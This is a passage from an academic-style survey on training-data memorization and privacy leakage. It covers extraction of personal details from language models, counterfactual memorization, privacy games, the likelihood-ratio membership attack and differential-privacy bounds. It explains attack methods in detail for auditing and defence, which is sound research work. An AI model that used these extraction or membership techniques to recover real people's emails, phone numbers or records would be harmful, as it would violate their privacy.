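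Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the Enron passages from that model, while unlimited sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step would extract 9.0%. Greedy decoding can also give a misleading comparison of two models. Pythia with one billion parameters appeared riskier than GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion under the greedy test, but repeated sampling reversed the order. For a user who tries only a few times, though, the greedy rate can overstate the risk. The sampled rate for the 2.8-billion-parameter model approached the greedy rate only after more than 17 tries, even with p at 0.5.

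Exact matching misses copies with trivial changes, so Hayes and colleagues also defined a near-verbatim version, which accepts any continuation within a chosen distance of the original. This works well for prose, where a changed comma hardly matters, but poorly for email addresses. For example, patient4731@example.org is only a small edit away from the planted address but belongs to someone else.

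### Prompt length and bits

Another way to handle prompts that contain the text, such as "Repeat the following sentence", is to take the prompt's length into account. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), by Schwarzschild and colleagues, divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output it. The text counts as memorized if this ratio exceeds a threshold, such as the ratio that an ordinary compression program achieves. If the address has eight tokens and the shortest prompt that works has twelve, the ratio is 0.67, and the prompt probably supplied the address. A three-token prompt would give a ratio of 2.7, which suggests that the address came from the model.

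A short prompt can still produce a long text that the model has never seen. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model that calculates 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. They propose counting the bits that a model holds about a text beyond what general knowledge of such texts would supply. A text to which a model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode with that model's help. They compare the trained model with a reference that stands for general knowledge, and call the saving unintended memorization:

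unintended memorization = log₂(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference), or 0 if this is negative

For the address, the reference would capture the form but not the digits, so it would give the digits a probability of 1 in 10,000. The trained model gives them 1 in 1,000, so it holds log₂ 10, or about 3.3, of the secret's 13.3 bits. The result depends on a good reference. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model as the reference, and its training data included all the data used to train the model under test. If the larger model has also stored a text, the measure will show little memorization in the smaller model, even if the smaller model can easily reproduce that text.

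Random data avoids this problem, since there is nothing general to learn and the best possible reference is known. Morris and colleagues trained models on increasingly large random datasets until the total amount the models stored stopped rising. GPT-style models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

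If that figure holds for larger models, one with eight billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on around seven terabytes of text, about 2,000 times as much. That model could not have stored most of its training data word for word, but it could have stored thousands of books. The capacity limit is therefore little help in determining whether it stored any particular text.

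### A famous poem and the counterfactual measure

Most of these tests give a high score to text that everybody quotes. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, wanted to filter out such text, so they adapted Feldman's with-and-without comparison:

counterfactual memorization = average performance on the text of models trained with it − average performance of models trained without it

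Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues measure performance as the share of tokens for which the model's top choice is right, given the true text up to that point. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates this definition. For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Text in capitals, tables and mixtures of languages scored highest, at up to about 0.65. A stock-market article made from a template, with only the company and the figures changed, scored 0.04.

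The score averages over a whole document, so it can hide a short secret. Suppose models trained with the planted note get two of the four digits right when given the digits before them, and models trained without it get 0.4 right on average. In a 400-token note, the digits then add only 0.004 to the score.

Extraction and the counterfactual measure can give very different results for the same text, such as Shelley's sonnet "Ozymandias", which appears on many web pages. A large model trained on those pages can reproduce the poem from its opening line, so the poem counts as memorized under extraction tests. But as with the duplicated tabby, leaving one copy out of training changes little, so each page has a counterfactual score close to zero.

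| Measure | The address, in one note | "Ozymandias", on many pages |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10 out of a possible 13.3 | Undefined: there is no list of equally plausible poems |
| Discoverable extraction, greedy | No | Yes |
| (1,000, 0.5)-discoverable extraction | Yes | Yes |
| k-eidetic memorization, k = 1 | Only if some short prompt yields it | No: too many documents contain it |
| Compression ratio | 0.67 | Far above 1 |
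| Unintended memorization | 3.3 bits | Near zero if the reference has stored it too |
| Counterfactual memorization | 0.004 from the digits | Near zero |

The model has stored the poem, but no single page containing it is responsible. Removing every copy at once would give a high counterfactual score, so the score depends on what the tester treats as one record. The same applies to a patient's address that appears in fifty notes. Each note scores low, but the model still outputs the address.

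In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a case in which training records changed a model a good deal without the model being able to repeat them. They trained 1,000 copies of a language model on random halves of 1,500 questions and answers. Some records were unique, and others had four near-duplicates that differed in one token of the answer. Leaving out a unique record raised the model's loss on it by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates. Yet the models' output overlapped less with the true answers for unique records, scoring 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for records with near-duplicates.

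The same pattern appeared in the news collection that Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues used, where no text had been planted. Among about 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, the counterfactual score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Repetition can also make it harder to detect whether a particular copy was in the training data.

With-and-without scores also exist for image models. Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, compared the log probability a model assigns to an image when trained with and without it. Images with high scores were not always outliers, and some reached high scores far too early in training for overfitting in the usual sense to explain them.

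### Size, repetition and prompt length

The classic measurements of what makes extraction easier are those of Carlini, Lee and colleagues from 2022, on GPT-Neo models with up to six billion parameters. Extraction grew roughly in line with the logarithm of each of three quantities, so every doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

- **Model size.** A tenfold increase raised the share of extractable passages by 19 points.
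- **Repetition.** Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, and did so far more often for passages with hundreds of copies.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model reproduced 33% of passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt.

These percentages come from a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text, so they are not rates for all the training data. Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, which could explain the first trend. Carlini, Lee and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger GPT-2 models did not complete more passages than smaller ones.

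Recent work has shifted from testing whether models reproduce passages to testing whether they reproduce personal details. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) took 500 documents from Pythia's training data, each with a real email address or telephone number, and sampled 32 continuations of the text just before each one. A document counted only if the model printed the exact address or number and did not print it after an unrelated prefix. The share of documents that counted rose from 5.6% for the 410-million-parameter model to 16.6% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. For email addresses alone, the larger model reached 21.3%. The rate was 36% in computer code and configuration files but 12% in ordinary prose.

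Maricato attributes each such leak to the specific document. The control rules out strings that the model prints everywhere, but the model could still have learned the string from other copies in similar surroundings, such as a programmer's address at the top of a hundred files. Ruling that out would require training a model without the document.

A version of Pythia trained on data with near-duplicate documents removed had a leakage rate of 14.0%, compared with 12.8% for the standard model of the same size. The difference could be due to chance, and the test could have missed a reduction of a few percentage points. This version was also trained on its smaller dataset about one and a half times, and this repetition may have offset some of the benefit of removing duplicates.

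Noor and colleagues controlled repetition directly, by planting each address or number between 1 and 50 times in the fine-tuning data. Without any privacy protection, greedy decoding extracted these shares:

| Model | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16% | 64% | 95% | not given here |
| Gemma-2-2B | 47% | 88% | not given here | not given here |
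| Gemma-3-1B | near 0% | near 0% | 8% | 62% |
| VaultGemma-1B | not given here | not given here | 6% | 46% |

The number of copies needed for extraction varies widely even between models of similar size, so no single number is safe for every model. Half of the planted values could be extracted from LLaMA-3.2-1B by ten copies, while extracting half from Gemma-3-1B took more than twenty. Because each level of repetition used different addresses and numbers, Noor and colleagues also planted the same 50 values at every level in Gemma-2-2B. Extraction rose from none at one copy to 36% at five, 90% at ten and 98% at fifty, so repetition itself caused the increase.

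### Books and production models

Pythia's training data is public, so testers can prompt the model with real prefixes from that data and check whether its output matches the original text. The developers of most production models do not publish their training data, so an outsider who receives a plausible address often cannot tell whether it came from that data or was made up. Books are easier to check because a tester with a copy can compare the model's output with the text, and a long exact match is very unlikely to occur by chance.

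Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used this approach in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025; conference version 2026). According to Maricato's summary, memorization varied sharply across models and books. A single extraction rate for a model is therefore a poor guide to how much it memorized of any one author's work. A match also doesn't show where the model got the text. Like the poem "Ozymandias", a popular novel may have reached the training data through many quotations and copies, so removing the book itself might change little.

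## Privacy leakage as evidence about one record

A long exact match between a model's output and a text shows that the text was in the model's training data, but not which copy the model learned it from. Privacy questions usually concern one person's record, so a definition of leakage has to compare a model trained with that record to one trained without it. Leakage is how much more an observer can learn about the record from the first model than from the second.

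Dwork's example of a smoker named Mary shows why the definition needs its second half. Suppose 10,000 smokers join a study and 1,500 of them, including Mary, develop cancer. The study's estimate of a smoker's risk is 15%, and without Mary's record it would have been 14.99%. An insurer who had put Mary's risk at 2% now raises it by 13 percentage points, but her own record accounts for less than a hundredth of a point. The rest of the increase applies equally to smokers who never took part. The finding also helps Mary, who in Dwork's telling joins a program to quit smoking.

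A published statistic can still leak information about one person. If the study had only five smokers and Mary was the only one with cancer, the cancer rate among smokers would be 20% with her record and 0% without it. Anyone who knew that the other four didn't have cancer could work out Mary's diagnosis from the published rate.

In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a method that predicts people's ethnicity from their name and neighborhood. When a woman moves house, the prediction about her can change, although her ethnicity has not. The prediction comes from a statistical relationship, not from her record. Han and Wang point out in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* that an accurate inference from other people's records can still disclose something private. Deleting the person's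 own record would not prevent that disclosure, so it is a different problem from leakage and needs a different remedy.

### Three guessing games

Researchers make the definition of leakage precise with games, a device from cryptography. A challenger runs an experiment that contains a secret, and an attacker tries to guess it. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, collected the many versions in use and wrote them in a common form. The main ones for individual records are:

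| Game | What the challenger draws at random | What the attacker sees | How the attacker wins | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A training set, then either one of its records or a new record, with equal chance | The model and the record | Says which kind of record it is | 50% |
| Attribute inference | The same | The model and part of the record, such as the blood results | Names a missing part, such as the outcome | Success rate on new records |
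| Reconstruction | One secret record, which joins a training set that the attacker otherwise knows | The model and all the other records | Produces the secret record, or something close enough | Best guess without the model |

The attacker's advantage is how far its success rate exceeds the baseline. In the membership game, researchers double this difference so that a perfect attacker scores 1. The test in the introduction was right 57.5% of the time, so its advantage is 0.15, the same 15 points as before.

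Small changes to the rules can alter what a game measures. Suppose half the records in a population are identical blank forms, and the challenger draws non-members only from outside the training set. The training set almost certainly contains a blank form, so blank forms almost never appear as non-members. An attacker who answers "member" for blank forms and "non-member" for everything else gets an advantage of nearly 50 points without looking at the model. Yeom and colleagues avoid this by drawing the new record from the whole population, even though it may occasionally be in the training set.

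The risk being measured also depends on who chooses the record. Choosing it at random measures the risk to an average patient, while letting the attacker choose measures the risk to the most exposed one. If a patient has fifty notes, the challenger can include or leave out all fifty together, which can detect leakage that removing a single note would miss.

The baseline for attribute inference follows the same reasoning as the smoking study. Suppose treatment works for 60% of patients, so an outsider who always guesses "it worked" is right 60% of the time. The hospital's model is right for 100% of members (patients in its training data) and 88% of new patients. Using the model improves the outsider's accuracy by 40 percentage points for members and 28 for new patients. Yeom and colleagues count only the 12-point difference, which depends on having been in the training data. Salem and colleagues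 describe a separate game, model inversion, for inferences about the general population, and consider it debatable whether success there is a privacy risk.

Reconstruction needs more care because some records are easy to guess. In *Data Reconstruction*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) imagine a collection in which half the images are the Mona Lisa and the rest are photographs of private citizens. Someone who has never seen the model can "reconstruct" an image from almost any such collection by guessing the Mona Lisa. If that guess sets the baseline, its success rate is close to 100%, so no attack can beat it by much, even one that recovers a citizen's photograph.

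Cohen and colleagues therefore compare each attacker's output with the real training set and, as a baseline, with a fresh dataset from the same source. The Mona Lisa would match both, but the citizen's photograph would match only the training set. The same check separates two cases from the previous section. A fresh collection of web pages would also contain "Ozymandias", so a model that recites the poem has not leaked anything in this sense. But a fresh set of hospital notes would be very unlikely to contain the planted address, so a model that helps an attacker find it has leaked the address.

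Extraction is a form of reconstruction with a less informed attacker, who can query the model but does not know the other records. Salem and colleagues describe the attack on GPT-2 as a game the attacker wins by recovering any training record, and the canary test as a game in which the attacker must recover a particular secret.

### What success at one game proves about another

An attacker who can win one of these games can often win another. For example, the outsider who uses the hospital's model to guess treatment outcomes is right for 100% of members and 88% of new patients. To play the membership game, the outsider hides the outcome in the record, guesses it with the model, and answers "member" if the guess was right. This catches every member but wrongly flags 88% of non-members, so the membership advantage is 12 percentage points, the same as the attribute inference advantage.

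This kind of conversion is called a reduction. Because it works for every possible attribute attack, it proves that if no membership attack on a model can exceed 12 points, no attribute attack can either.

The conversion in the other direction is much weaker. Suppose the missing attribute has m possible values. The attacker picks one at random, fills it in, and runs a membership test on the completed record. If the test returns "member", the attacker names that value. The pick has only a 1 in m chance of being right, so the advantage shrinks by a factor of m. With two possible values, a membership advantage of 15 points becomes 7.5 points. With 10,000 possible addresses, it becomes 0.0015 points.

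Salem and colleagues bring these results together with others. One of them involves a game version of differential privacy, in which the attacker chooses two datasets that differ in one record and must tell which of them produced the model. They prove or cite these links:

| If attackers do badly at | they must also do badly at | Factor lost |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Attribute inference | None |
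| Attribute inference | Membership inference | Number of possible attribute values |
| Reconstruction | Membership inference | Number of possible records |
| Telling two datasets apart | Membership inference | None |
| Telling two datasets apart | Reconstruction | Depends on how similar records are |

In the last row, an attacker who can reconstruct a record 90% of the time can tell the datasets apart with an advantage of about 80 points, provided two random records are nearly always clearly different.

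The factor in the third row makes that link almost useless in practice. If there are 10,000 possible records, ruling out a membership advantage of 1 percentage point requires proving that the reconstruction advantage is below one in a million. There are vastly more than 10,000 possible X-rays. Salem and colleagues warn that a reduction with a very small constant can mislead. Evidence that nobody can reconstruct a hospital's X-rays therefore gives patients almost no assurance that their membership is secret.

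Resistance to membership inference does not guarantee resistance to reconstruction. Suppose each record is a random four-digit code and the "model" is the last four digits of the sum of all the codes. An attacker who knows every code but one can find the missing code by subtraction. In the membership game, the attacker knows only one code. The sum of the others is equally likely to end in any four digits, so the attacker learns nothing from the model about whether that code was included. Salem and colleagues prove that resistance to membership inference does guarantee resistance to reconstruction if the membership attacker also knows all the other records.

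In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a fact about the source of the training data, such as the share of smokers. Property inference has no link in either direction with any of these games. A model can protect every participant and still reveal that share, as the smoking study can.

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of data leakage, and attribute inference and extraction as stronger attacks. This helps explain why audits often use membership tests. A reduction covers every possible attacker, but auditors can run only the attacks they have, so a low score may come from a weak attack rather than a model that leaks little.

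### The likelihood-ratio attack

The usual choice for a strong membership test is the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* introduced. For one record, it works as follows:

1. Collect data from the same source as the training data, and train many reference models on random samples of it, half with the record and half without.
2. Find each reference model's confidence p in the record's correct label, and convert it to a logit, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).
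3. Fit one bell curve to the logits of the models trained with the record, and another to those of the models trained without it. Each curve has a mean and a spread (its standard deviation).
4. Find the logit of the model under attack, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.
5. Answer "member" if this ratio is above a threshold, chosen to keep the false positive rate low.

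The logit turns a confidence of 50% into 0, 90% into 2.2, 99% into 4.6 and 99.9% into 6.9. Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, so a bell curve fits them badly, but it fits logits fairly well. Attackers care about rare errors. With 128 models trained without the record, simple counting cannot measure the rate of an event that happens once in a thousand models, but a fitted curve can estimate it.

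Here are invented figures for the hospital's odd patient, whose blood results pointed to failure although the treatment worked, and for a routine patient:

| | Odd patient | Routine patient |
|---|---|---|
| Logits with the record: mean and spread | 3.0 and 1.0 | 3.0 and 1.0 |
| Logits without the record: mean and spread | −1.0 and 1.0 | 2.8 and 1.0 |
| Confidence of the model under attack | 90% (logit 2.2) | 90% (logit 2.2) |
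| Ratio | 120 | 0.87 |

For the odd patient, 2.2 is 0.8 spreads from the first mean but 3.2 spreads from the second. When the spreads are equal, the ratio is e raised to half the difference between the squares of these distances, which is about 120. The model's confidence would be very unlikely if it had not been trained on her record. For the routine patient, the same confidence is slightly more likely if the model was not trained on the record than if it was.

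Suppose the attacker answers "member" when the ratio is above 78. For the odd patient, the attacker gives this answer for 82% of models trained on her record and 0.1% of models trained without it. For the routine patient, the attacker practically never gives it, because the two curves almost coincide.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test can catch more members than a likelihood ratio test with the same false positive rate. That guarantee applies when the ratio is computed from everything the attacker sees. LiRA reduces a whole model to one number and assumes that number follows a bell curve, so a better attack may exist.

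The attack takes a lot of computing, but the same set of reference models can be used for every record, as in Feldman and Zhang's experiments. The original tests of LiRA used 256 models for most datasets. Training one on CIFAR-10 took about six minutes, so training the whole set took roughly a day of computing.

An "offline" version, which takes less compute, trains only models without the record, so the attacker can prepare them before choosing a target. The attacker then estimates how often such models would be at least as confident as the one under attack, which is 0.07% of the time for the odd patient and 73% for the routine one. On CIFAR-10, the offline version identified 7.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 8.4% for the full attack.

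The attacker does not need any of the target model's training data. The offline attack worked just as well when the reference models' data did not overlap with that training data, though it identified fewer members when the reference data came from a different source. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) found that LiRA's positive answers can be less reliable under realistic conditions.

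### One threshold for every record

The simplest membership test needs no reference models. It labels a record a member if the model's loss on that record is below a threshold that is the same for every record. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* found that this test was right about 60% of the time on a CIFAR-10 model with 92% accuracy on new images. The test was useless for identifying members, since only 48% of the images in the lowest 1% by loss were members. It was good at ruling out membership, since every image in the highest 1% was a non-member.

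Some records are easy to predict. The model's loss on the routine patient's record is low whether or not the hospital trained on it, so a low loss is weak evidence of membership. The loss on the odd patient's record may be no lower, but it is much lower than it would have been if the hospital had left her record out. LiRA accounts for this difference in difficulty by comparing the loss on each record with that record's own two curves.

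The experiments in the same paper show how much calibration contributes. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the simple loss test identified 0.0% of members. Converting losses to logits and querying the model with mirrored and shifted copies of each image raised this only to 0.1% when every image had the same threshold. Giving each image its own threshold, with no other change, raised it to 1.7%, and the full attack reached 8.4%. An auditor who used only the loss test would have concluded that no member of this model's training set could be confidently identified.

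For a large model, training even one reference model may take too much compute. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) instead estimates a record's difficulty by measuring the target model's own confidence on similar records it was not trained on. For the unusual patient, these neighbors could be new patients with nearly the same blood results. They must not be too similar, or the model's response to them will also reflect the record being tested.

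They tested this with deliberately mislabelled images, which are much easier to detect than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, an existing test without calibration identified 23% of members, their best method 85% and offline LiRA 97%. Much of the benefit of reference models is therefore available without training any. However, their best method also required a copy of the model from early in training, which an outside attacker would rarely have.

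### The same model, seen by different observers

How much a model leaks depends on what the observer can see. Suppose the hospital's website reports only "will work" or "will fail", without a confidence. According to the curves above, 99.9% of models trained on the odd patient's record would predict her result correctly, compared with 16% of models trained without it. An observer who answers "member" when the prediction is right has an advantage of 84 points but a false positive rate of 16%, and can't lower that rate by choosing a stricter threshold because the website gives only two possible answers. With the confidence, the observer can identify 82% of the models trained on her record at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Hiding the confidence makes the observer less certain about her but does not stop the leak. For the routine patient, the model would be right 99.9% of the time with the record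 and 99.7% without it, so the prediction alone reveals almost nothing.

An observer who sees only labels can also query slightly altered versions of a record and check when the label changes. By 2021, such attacks could match the average accuracy of attacks that used confidences, but *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* left open whether they worked at low false positive rates. The original LiRA attack uses only the confidence in the correct label, though an observer may see more. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) varies what the observer sees and applies the likelihood-ratio test to that information.

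Access to a model's parameters has helped little with membership inference. Jebreel and colleagues report that it sometimes yields marginal gains, because the loss on a record is the strongest single sign of membership, and a user without the parameters can calculate that loss from the model's confidence.

Reconstruction depends far more on access to the model. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares ten attacks on image models, eight of which need the model's internals, such as its parameters or the gradients used to update them. Some of what these attacks produce is not leakage about a single record. Some researchers argue that one family of them recovers only a representative image for each class. A typical face for a class, like a smoker's typical risk, may be much the same regardless of which individuals were in the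 training data.

Observers who can follow the training process may learn even more. One of the ten attacks compares a model before and after an update to reconstruct the records used in the update. On CIFAR-100, one of Rita and colleagues' methods caught 75% of mislabelled images, and 99% when they added a copy of the model from early in training, with the same finished model in both cases.

### Stored and disclosed information

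Leakage can vary while the parameters stay the same, so memorization and leakage need separate names. Usynin and colleagues use "memorisation" for the information a model can store about individual records and "leakage" for the information it reproduces when someone queries it. Their definition of leakage is broader than the one used here because it does not subtract what a model trained without the record would have revealed.

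An output filter can reduce leakage without changing what the model has memorized. Suppose the hospital adds one that compares everything the model writes with the training notes and replaces any match with a refusal. Users can no longer extract a note word for word, but the parameters are unchanged, and anyone who obtains a copy of them can run the model without the filter. The second premise, that someone can read out whatever a model has stored, now fails for users of the website but may still hold for an employee with access to the files.

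The filter could also create a new leak. An outsider who has an old copy of a patient's note can ask the model to repeat it. If the filter blocks the response, the outsider learns that the note was in the training data. This would work even if the model had stored nothing from the note, because the information comes from the filter's list. The filter would therefore reduce extraction but make membership inference almost perfect.

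Usynin and colleagues point out that a privacy audit is designed to measure leakage rather than memorization. It finds the records most susceptible to the attack, which may not be the ones the model has stored most completely. In the hospital example from the introduction, an extraction audit through the website would find nothing, but the same audit on the unfiltered model could still recover the note that the tester printed.

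## The argument that memorization is leakage

The case for treating memorization and leakage as the same thing is strongest when the observer has unfiltered access to the model and when "memorization" is used in Feldman's sense, which compares models trained with and without a record. The definition of leakage uses the same comparison.

### Label memorization as a membership test

If a model predicts a patient's outcome correctly in 95% of the training runs that include her record and in 20% of the runs that leave it out, her label memorization score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75.

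Now hand an outsider her record and a model from one of these runs, without revealing which kind of run it was. The outsider answers "member" if the model gets her outcome right. The true positive rate is 95%, the false positive rate is 20%, and the membership advantage is 0.75. The score and the advantage are the same subtraction. Choi, Tople and colleagues (2023), in *Why Train More?*, state the result as a theorem:

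best membership advantage on a record ≥ label memorization score of that record

The outsider needs no reference models for this test, though without them it is hard to know how far to trust the answer.

The argument extends beyond labels to any score between 0 and 1 that a tester can compute from a model, such as its confidence in the right outcome. If the tester answers "member" with a probability equal to that score, the advantage is the average score with the record minus the average score without it, which is the record's counterfactual memorization for that score. Conversely, every membership test is itself a score of 1 for "member" and 0 for "non-member". The highest advantage that any test can reach on a record therefore equals the highest counterfactual memorization that any such score can give it, so memorization and membership leakage are the same quantity in this broad sense.

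Label memorization is only one possible score, so it can understate the leak. For the odd patient whose two bell curves had means of 3 and −1, checking the label gives an advantage of 84 points. Answering "member" whenever the logit is above 1, halfway between the means, raises the advantage to 95 points.

### The cap that differential privacy sets on both

Differential privacy restricts the two probabilities in this comparison, so it limits memorization and membership advantage together. Let p be the chance of a correct prediction with the record, and q the chance without it. Under pure differential privacy, the version without δ,

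p ≤ e^ε × q

1 − q ≤ e^ε × (1 − p)

The upper line concerns correct predictions and the lower line wrong ones. Adding the two lines, and writing m for the score p − q, gives 1 + m ≤ e^ε × (1 − m). Rearranged, this is

m ≤ (e^ε − 1) ÷ (e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is simply the name of this fraction. A score of 0.75 requires e^ε to be at least 1.75 ÷ 0.25 = 7, so ε must be at least 1.95. Nothing in the derivation depends on labels, so the cap holds for every membership test.

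Adding the lines loses some information. The model is correct in 95% of the runs with the record and 20% of the runs without it, a ratio of 4.75, which requires an ε of at least 1.56. It is wrong in 5% of the runs with the record and 80% of the runs without it, a ratio of 16, which requires an ε of at least 2.77. If the hospital had claimed an ε of 2, the score of 0.75 would be compatible with that claim, but the error rates would refute it, given enough runs to rule out chance.

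Published upper bounds are looser. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of 1 − e^(−ε) on label memorization, which follows from the upper line alone. Yeom and colleagues prove a bound of e^ε − 1 on membership advantage, where ε is defined for replacing one record with another.

| ε | tanh(ε/2) | 1 − e^(−ε) | e^ε − 1 |
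|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.63 | above 1, so no limit |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.86 | above 1, so no limit |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.9997 | above 1, so no limit |

Ravikumar and colleagues also tested their limit on the 500 images in CIFAR-100 with the highest label memorization scores. They trained 240 networks with differential privacy, 40 at each of six values of ε from 1 to 50, leaving a random half of the 500 images out of each network's training data. The average score rose with ε and stayed far below the limit. Only the networks with an ε of 1 really tested the limit, because at the next value, 10, it is 0.99995, and no score can exceed 1.

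### The generalization gap as an average advantage

Yeom and colleagues connected leakage to the generalization gap with an attack that works for any loss with a maximum value, B. The attacker looks up the model's loss on a record and answers "non-member" with probability loss ÷ B. If the maximum is 5 and the average loss is 0.1 on members and 0.7 on new records, the attacker answers "non-member" for 2% of members and 14% of new records. The advantage is 12 points. In general,

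membership advantage of this attack = generalization gap ÷ B

With the 0-1 loss, B is 1 and the attack answers "member" whenever the model predicts the label correctly. Its advantage then equals the generalization gap, which by Feldman's identity almost equals the average label memorization. For the hospital's model, the advantage, the gap and the average memorization are all 0.12.

For models that predict a number, such as a drug dose, Yeom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and that the attacker knows how widely errors spread for members and for new records. The attacker answers "member" when the error is small enough to be more likely under the members' curve. The advantage is zero when the two spreads are equal. It is about 32 points when errors on new records spread twice as widely as errors on members, and it approaches 100 as that ratio grows.

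These results show that a large gap implies leakage, but every quantity in them is an average over both records and possible training sets. The hospital's figure of 0.12 therefore cannot show how the exposure is spread across patients.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 2,000 synthetic files about job applicants, plus 20 examples that asked for an applicant's favorite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the file. They stopped training when held-out loss was lowest, as a careful practitioner would. The average loss looked healthy, but membership scores separated the 20 secret numbers from unseen ones almost perfectly.

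### Evidence from trained classifiers

If memorization and leakage are the same, attacks should succeed most often on the records with the highest memorization scores. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this with seven membership attacks on CIFAR-100 in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*. They sorted the images into 20 groups by Feldman and Zhang's published label memorization scores, then measured the share of members in each group that each attack correctly identified.

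LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, identified a larger share of training images as their memorization scores rose, as did two simpler attacks that also compare the model with reference models. Four other attacks, including plain thresholds on confidence and on loss, identified a smaller share as scores rose. Images with high scores are hard, and even after training on them a network is less confident about them than about easy images it has never seen. A stricter threshold therefore discards the most exposed training images first.

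The loss attack and LiRA had similar overall accuracy, at 75% and 80%, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the loss attack identified 0.14% of members and LiRA identified 25.7%.

Choi and colleagues asked whether exposed records are simply unusual ones. They mixed handwritten digits with other images, including photographs of house numbers and pictures of objects relabelled as digits. Software that detects unusual images predicted vulnerability only moderately well, with a correlation of at most 0.55, and label memorization predicted it better. On added images with high memorization scores, the LiRA attack reached an AUC of 1.0 and identified more than 96% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

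In some tests, fewer than 20 reference models were enough to attack highly memorized records, while randomly chosen records often needed more than 200. Choi and colleagues argue that the number needed is inversely proportional to the memorization score. Their proof gives only a lower limit on that number, so the support for exact proportionality comes from the experiments.

Language models fine-tuned as classifiers show the same agreement. Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, trained models with about seven billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions. They ranked the training records by LiRA's success rate and again by counterfactual memorization. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, was above 0.75 in every setting and reached 0.88. The rankings agreed best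 on strongly memorized records.

These high correlations are less surprising because the measurements of memorization and leakage overlap. Choi and colleagues describe LiRA as memorization estimation followed by a hypothesis test, and Dentan and colleagues calculated both of their rankings from the distance between a model's top two answers, in models trained with and without each record. Dentan and colleagues also note that researchers usually define memorization in classifiers as vulnerability to membership inference, which makes the agreement true by definition. The studies confirm that a practical attack comes close to the theoretical comparison, but they can't show that some independent kind of memorization causes leakage.

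### The weaker link to the generalization gap

The generalization gap is a more independent quantity, and its link to leakage weakens when the attack improves. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different kinds of data augmentation, which alters the training images or labels to improve accuracy on new images. Across these networks, the correlation between leakage and the gap was 0.708 under a confidence attack and 0.221 under LiRA, the stronger attack.

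The results on CIFAR-100 include a clear case of similar gaps with different leakage:

| Training method | Generalization gap (points) | Members LiRA caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.7 | 34.2% |
| Label smoothing: slightly less certain target labels | 27.8 | 39.2% |
| DisturbLabel: some labels randomly replaced during training | 28.1 | 19.5% |
| Adversarial training: images altered to fool the network | 48.2 | 68.6% |

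Label smoothing and DisturbLabel produced almost the same gap, but the network with label smoothing leaked twice as much by this measure. The gap is still related to leakage, since adversarial training widened it and leakage rose sharply. These results don't contradict the theorem of Yeom and colleagues, which concerns the average advantage of one simple attack. The true positive rate at 0.1% false positives reflects the most exposed records, and two networks with the same average advantage can differ greatly in how many such records they have.

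Li and colleagues also estimated label memorization scores for 5,000 images under three of the methods they tested. Adversarial training increased leakage and generally raised the scores, while DisturbLabel reduced leakage and lowered many of the highest scores. Random changes to brightness and color left both leakage and the scores about the same.

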